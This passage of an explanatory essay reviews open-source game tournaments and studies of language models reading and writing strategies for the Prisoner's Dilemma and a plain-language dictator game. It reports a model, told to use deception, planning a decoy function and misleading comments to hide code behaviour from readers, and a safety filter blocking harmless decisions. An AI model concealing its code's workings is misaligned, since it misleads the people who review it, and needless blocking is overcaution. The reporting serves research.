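The betting gave entrants another motive. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit one program to win and two helpers that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else, and to bet on the winner. Because the helpers would defect deliberately, their defections wouldn't be evidence of whether their designs could have cooperated. His account is one participant's recollection and includes no scores, so it shows what people tried but not how well it worked.

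In the same conversation, Oesterheld remembered a winner of the earlier tournament that contained the right words and defected anyway. This does not match the published results, in which the 2013 winner acted at random. However, the program that came last in that tournament did check for words. It cooperated with opponents whose code contained "quine" or contained neither "eval" nor "thread".

### Can language models read a strategy?

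Many entrants in the 2013 tournament had ideas they could not turn into working Scheme. Language models make the coding much easier, but they may not be able to understand other programs or write compatible ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested understanding. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

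The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time without comments or the strategies' names, and 84 per cent of the time when every name in the code was also replaced with a meaningless string. The models were therefore following the code's logic and not just recognising famous strategies by name. They made significantly more mistakes about programs that use random numbers, such as εGFB.

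These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. The test is also easier than a program game, because predicting what a program does against CooperateBot does not require predicting what it does against an opponent that also reads the program's code.

### Programs that one model wrote for both sides

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model then received the results and the opponent's code, and wrote a new program for each side. This happened ten times in each of ten runs. The players differed only in their instructions, which were to maximise their score, to maximise it cooperatively and without deception, or to maximise it using deception where that helped.

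Programs from different models never played each other, and after the first attempt the programs were not written independently. A second model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. These games therefore show how designers adapt to each other over time, which strangers who each submit a program once cannot do.

The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first attempt. The model then adjusted its strategy between attempts, and the programs grew simpler. Many became variants of tit for tat, which does not require reading the opponent's code.

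Players with deceptive instructions tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not do much better than them. Their most elaborate deceptions came in a second game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and each loses points when the other takes coins of their colour. In one run, the model identified the simple rule its opponent always followed and planned a program that would simulate the opponent to predict its next move. To mislead anyone reading the code, the plan included a harmless-looking function that would never be used and comments that did not mention the simulation.

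Which instructions succeeded also depended on the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics, the population model that Duclaux and colleagues used, to the average payoffs. In the coin game, players who simply maximised their score took over the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

### Programs written without contact

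A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to separate authorship. DeepSeek-V3 wrote two programs for a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in two separate attempts with no contact between them. Its instructions were to write a program that uses simple tools, such as keyword searches, to cooperate with similar programs even if their text is not identical. This is an attempt to keep the idea behind CwC without its sensitivity to differences in spacing.

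Over ten such pairs, the programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5 per cent). After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated in 305 of 306 moves. Of the 58 defections, 57 came in the first round or after a round in which at least one program had defected. Some pairs failed to establish cooperation or to recover it.

It is unclear how much comparing code contributed to the cooperation. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive, and two tit-for-tat players cooperate without reading each other's code. Both programs also came from the same model with the same instructions, so their authors had far more in common than two strangers would. The result shows that programs with different text can often cooperate when their authors have the same plan, but not what happens when the plans differ.

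### Strategies in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026) replaces code with short strategy documents in English. A language model reads two of them and decides what the first would do to the second. Glass argues that the field's history supports this approach, since analysis of code worked so badly in 2013 that the top three entrants didn't use it. The 100 reruns weaken that argument, although the programs that overtook the random ones succeeded mainly by defecting.

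In a dictator game, one player decides alone whether to share a sum of money or take all of it. Here the sum is 60, and every pair of strategies plays twice, switching roles. Glass assumes that extra money matters less the more a player has. Under this assumption, each player's total payoff over the two games is 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55. These payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

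Nine strategies took part, and each also played against its own copy:

| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | if the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | with cooperators, unless they are also generous to selfish strategies | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | if the recipient would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | with strategies that follow similar rules of reciprocity | 56.30 |
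| **Anti-exploiter** | with strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| **Universalizability** | if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 |
| **Intelligence** | if the recipient's choice depends on its opponent in a non-trivial way | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | always | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | never | 40.43 |

All seven conditional strategies beat the two unconditional ones. The seven form 21 mixed pairs among themselves. In Glass's results, both strategies share in 15 of these pairs, one shares and the other takes in five, and both take in one.

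Cooperation coalition and Chivalry are the one pair that fails completely to cooperate. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous shares unconditionally, which rewards selfish strategies. Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from Generous, so it takes from the coalition. The coalition counts any strategy that won't share with it as selfish, so it takes from Chivalry in return. Both strategies share with cooperators and punish defectors, and neither document contains a mistake. Their authors disagree about how to treat a third party, as the designers of TitForTatBot and EBot did.

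The one-sided results have a similar cause. The coalition takes from Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence because it classifies them as too generous. Chivalry takes from Conditional cooperator and Intelligence because those two would take from Generous.

Mirror shares with every strategy except Selfish, but it finishes first only because Chivalry is present. If Chivalry were absent and the other decisions stayed the same, the coalition would finish about 2.7 points ahead of Mirror, because no other strategy punishes the coalition for taking from generous strategies.

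### The judge's part in cooperation

Mirror is the naive copying program written in prose. When it plays a copy of itself, its rule is equally consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided that two Mirrors would share, since a reciprocal strategy is cooperative in spirit. Glass acknowledges that the judge, not the strategy, produced this outcome. A designer who submits Mirror relies on the judge to choose between sharing and taking, a choice that εGFB's designer has to write into the program.

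A judge that reads for meaning also ignores spaces and the order of clauses, so the problem of CwC and CwC′ largely disappears. But judges can still interpret the same document differently. Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeat all 81 decisions, and their answers matched the first judge's on 79 and 78, respectively. The disagreements all concerned borderline classifications, such as whether Anti-exploiter is generous enough for the coalition to punish. Three of the five one-sided pairs include a decision on which the judges differed.

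Safety filters meant to catch cyberattacks blocked eight of Claude Fable 5's decisions, all involving Chivalry's harmless document, so another model had to make those decisions.

Glass also modelled a population in which authors tend to choose strategies that do well against the current mixture. When this tendency was strong, about 80 per cent of random starting points led to equal parts Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. The rest led to a mixture of Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous, with almost no Cooperation coalition. Nearly everyone shares within each population, but a coalition member from the first and a follower of Chivalry from the second would take from each other.

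The nine documents total only about 500 words. They were chosen to represent different types of strategy, so the results show which ideas clash when a capable reader interprets them, but not how often strangers would choose clashing ideas. Glass's tournaments also forbid secret signals between strategies, which rules out the kind of text matching that entrants used on Manifold.
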